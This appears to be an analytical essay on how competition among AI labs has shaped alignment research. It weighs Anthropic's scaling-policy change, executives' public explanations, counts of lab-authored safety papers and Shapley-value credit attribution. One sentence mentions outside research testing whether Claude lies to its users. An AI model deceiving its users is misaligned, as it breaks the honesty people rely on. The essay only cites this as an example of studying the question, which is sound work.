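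The policy change was also less abrupt than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, says that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones set the pace, had not yet arisen. It changed the rule because of competition it expected, so an analyst who linked the change to the level of competition in February 2026 would be using the wrong level. That July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

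Anthropic blames competitors more in some explanations than in others. In the policy, it attributes the change to a collective action problem. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But in a blog post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the required safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone.

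Its example of such a safeguard is protection against the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND considers this currently impossible and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic would have had that problem even without rivals. Competition was clearly one of its reasons for dropping the old promise, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have kept the promise without competition.

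### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would take one alone, by giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. The other two are limits on the speed of progress, which would need coordination between companies in democratic countries, and a wider agreement, which would need governments around the world. He argued that labs wouldn't lose their commercial advantage if they coordinated their pacing.

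The essay suggests that Amodei expected a lab to fall behind if it slowed down much on its own. This is evidence of one executive's view of one trade-off, but it doesn't show how many people Anthropic would have moved to alignment if it had had no rivals. He also cited the Hugging Face hack and AI's growing role in building its own successors as reasons for wanting to slow down.

Anthropic later acted alone despite competition from other labs. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in November the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and was moving well over 100 technical staff to safety and related work, about as many as the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had counted there.

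### Why companies explain themselves as they do

A lab has reasons to exaggerate the influence of competition, whether that influence is good or bad for safety. If it drops a promise, blaming rivals makes the decision look unavoidable. If its rivals improve their safeguards, it can claim they followed its example. Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. But the British government had also asked labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of this might have happened anyway.

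Amodei's story about recruits has a similar weakness. Zvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice they think it values, which misleads other companies about what attracts recruits. Those companies might still adopt the practice, so competition could increase safety work even if they are wrong about what recruits want.

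Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down together. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation is usually acquired by the industry it governs. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits.

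None of this proves that Amodei is insincere. But we can't treat a company's public explanation as a measurement of its motives.

Statements to investors deserve a little more trust, because a company can get into legal trouble for false ones. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a critical commentator's blog, quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This suggests that Anthropic sees a trade-off between safety and speed. Still, a prospectus lists nearly everything that might go wrong, and the quoted warning gives no estimate of how large the slowdown could be.

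Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

### From one decision to the whole field

Even if every company had explained its decisions honestly, we couldn't add them up to get the effect on the field, because people who leave one team may keep working on alignment elsewhere. OpenAI's disbanded team had 25 people, equal to about 4% of the 600 technical safety staff in McAleese's 2025 estimate. If competition alone ended the team and all 25 stopped working on alignment, the field lost that 4%. If 15 of them carried on in other teams or at other labs, it lost 10 people, or less than 2%.

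The decisions outsiders hear about are also unrepresentative. People who leave in anger tell reporters about the requests their managers refused, but hardly anyone leaks an approval. Suppose competition led a lab to refuse ten requests for alignment staff and to approve thirty that it would otherwise have refused. A reporter might hear about all ten refusals and none of the approvals, and conclude that competition had crowded out alignment work.

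### A ceiling on the labs' own papers

Author lists put an upper limit on the share of safety papers that the labs helped write. Of the roughly 2,300 conference safety papers from 2019 to 2026 whose full text the compilers could retrieve, 107 have Google DeepMind authors, 74 have OpenAI authors and 51 have Anthropic authors. That makes at most 232 papers, or about 10%, and fewer if some papers have authors from more than one of the labs. The compilers think they missed about 10% of affiliations, so the limit should be a little higher, at around 258 papers, or 11%.

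Most of the growth would remain without these papers. Even if all 258 had appeared in 2025, removing them would leave 486 of that year's 744 safety papers, still 54 times as many as in 2019. If the labs' share in 2025 matched their 11% share over the whole period, they contributed to about 83 of the 744.

Many of the 83 papers would probably have been written without the labs. Over the whole period, Google DeepMind's researchers led only 42 of the 107 papers they co-wrote. On the others, the lab may have contributed a single co-author to a group of university researchers who would have written a similar paper anyway.

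This ceiling makes some claims about competition harder to defend. Take the claim that competition was responsible for half of the 744 papers in 2025, or 372. The three labs published at most about 83 papers, so at least about 289 of the 372 must have come from outsiders, which is about 44% of everything the outsiders published. The claim could be true, but anyone making it has to explain how rivalry between a few companies changed the research of people who don't work for them. Outsiders may have been influenced by access to better models or by the hope of a well-paid job at a lab.

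The ceiling limits how many papers competition can have added through the labs' own publishing, but not how many it prevented, because papers that were never published aren't in the data. If the three labs would have published three times as many safety papers without competition, competition prevented 516 papers, twice the ceiling.

It also covers only three companies. Strauss and colleagues credited Meta and Microsoft with 432 papers on generative AI, compared with 1,095 for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the ratio were the same for safety papers at the conferences, including Meta and Microsoft would raise the ceiling from 11% to about 16%.

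### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling doesn't cover alignment research that the labs keep private or publish only in reports or on their own websites.

The labs have a larger share of the people than of the papers. In McAleese's dataset, the same three companies employ 85 of 604 technical safety staff, or 14%. If we replace the 85 with Glass.ai's broader count of 373, which includes xAI, the labs' share rises to about 42%. We therefore can't use a limit calculated from one count to conclude anything definite about another.

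Counting authors also ignores influence. The 2017 paper on learning from human feedback is too old to be in the dataset, but many of the 457 later papers on alignment training presumably build on its method. If each of the 258 lab papers led to two papers by outsiders that wouldn't otherwise have existed, the labs would be responsible for 774 papers, a third of the total, though their names appear on only 11%.

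Models are probably the labs' largest contribution to outsiders' research. An outside doctoral student who tests whether Claude lies to its users couldn't have written her paper without Anthropic. A researcher could measure part of this contribution by recording which models each paper studies. But a monopolist would probably have sold access to a chatbot too. To find the effect of competition, we would need to know how much later the monopolist would have released it, how much more it would have charged, and what the student would have studied instead.

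### Dividing credit when causes multiply

Suppose we knew exactly how competition and investment affect alignment research. In an invented example, the field starts with 100 alignment papers a year. Competition doubles that number and investment triples it, so together they raise it to 600. How much of the increase of 500 is due to competition?

| | Added by competition | Added by investment |
|---|---|---|
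| Competition counted first | 100 | 400 |
| Investment counted first | 300 | 200 |
| Average | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) |

As with field size and safety share, the result depends on which cause is counted first. Competition's share of the increase is 20% if it is counted first and doubles the original 100 papers, but 60% if it is counted second, after investment has raised the number to 300. Economists call the average over all possible orders the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. The averages always add up to the whole increase, and the method favours neither cause.

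But the average depends on a convention for dividing the increase. Competition alone would have added 100 papers and investment alone 200. The remaining 200 required both, and the Shapley value splits them equally, which gives competition 40% of the increase. It would also be reasonable to split them in proportion to what each cause adds alone, which gives competition a third. Counting doublings, the earlier way around this problem, gives it 39%.

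Competition and investment grew over the same years, so their timing doesn't determine which to count first. It would if competition had doubled before investment began to grow. If each raised the number of papers at a steady percentage rate throughout, adding up their daily contributions also gives competition a 39% share. If competition grew mostly towards the end, its share would be closer to 60%.

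Competition's share also depends on whether the analyst groups the other causes together. Suppose public attention doubles the number of papers again, to 1,200. With three separate causes, competition's Shapley value is 29% of the increase. If the analyst treats investment and attention as one cause that multiplies papers by six, competition's share of the same increase is 32%.

All these calculations also leave out any investment that competition brought in. Suppose that without competition, investment would have multiplied papers by only 1.5 instead of 3. There would then have been 150 papers instead of 600, so the total effect of competition would be 450 papers, or 90% of the increase, while the direct effect would be 300 papers, or 60%.

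### The same problem in a race model

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows that the problem isn't caused by poor data. In the paper, three labs race for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger. They have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with about 6% under a common rule. Gan asks how much of this 69-percentage-point gap is due to the contest for the prize.

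If the contest is removed first, the probability falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab is first made to count all the danger from its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

The contest's share of the gap also depends on the assumed level of danger. If the racing labs have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 75%, the share is 69% when the contest is removed first and 20% when it is removed last, an average of 44%. So the assumed risk, as well as the order of removal, affects whether the contest explains more than half of the gap. Gan doesn't present any of these percentages as estimates for the real industry, and they concern risk, not the amount of alignment research.

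Even in a model where every equation is known exactly, competition's contribution can't be reduced to a single percentage. Perfect data on the real labs would have the same limitation. They might show that without competition there would have been 300 papers if investment had stayed the same, or 150 if some of it had disappeared. Somebody deciding whether to slow the race can use those numbers. To calculate competition's share of the credit, she would also have to choose a rule for dividing the papers that needed both competition and investment growth, because the data don't determine one.
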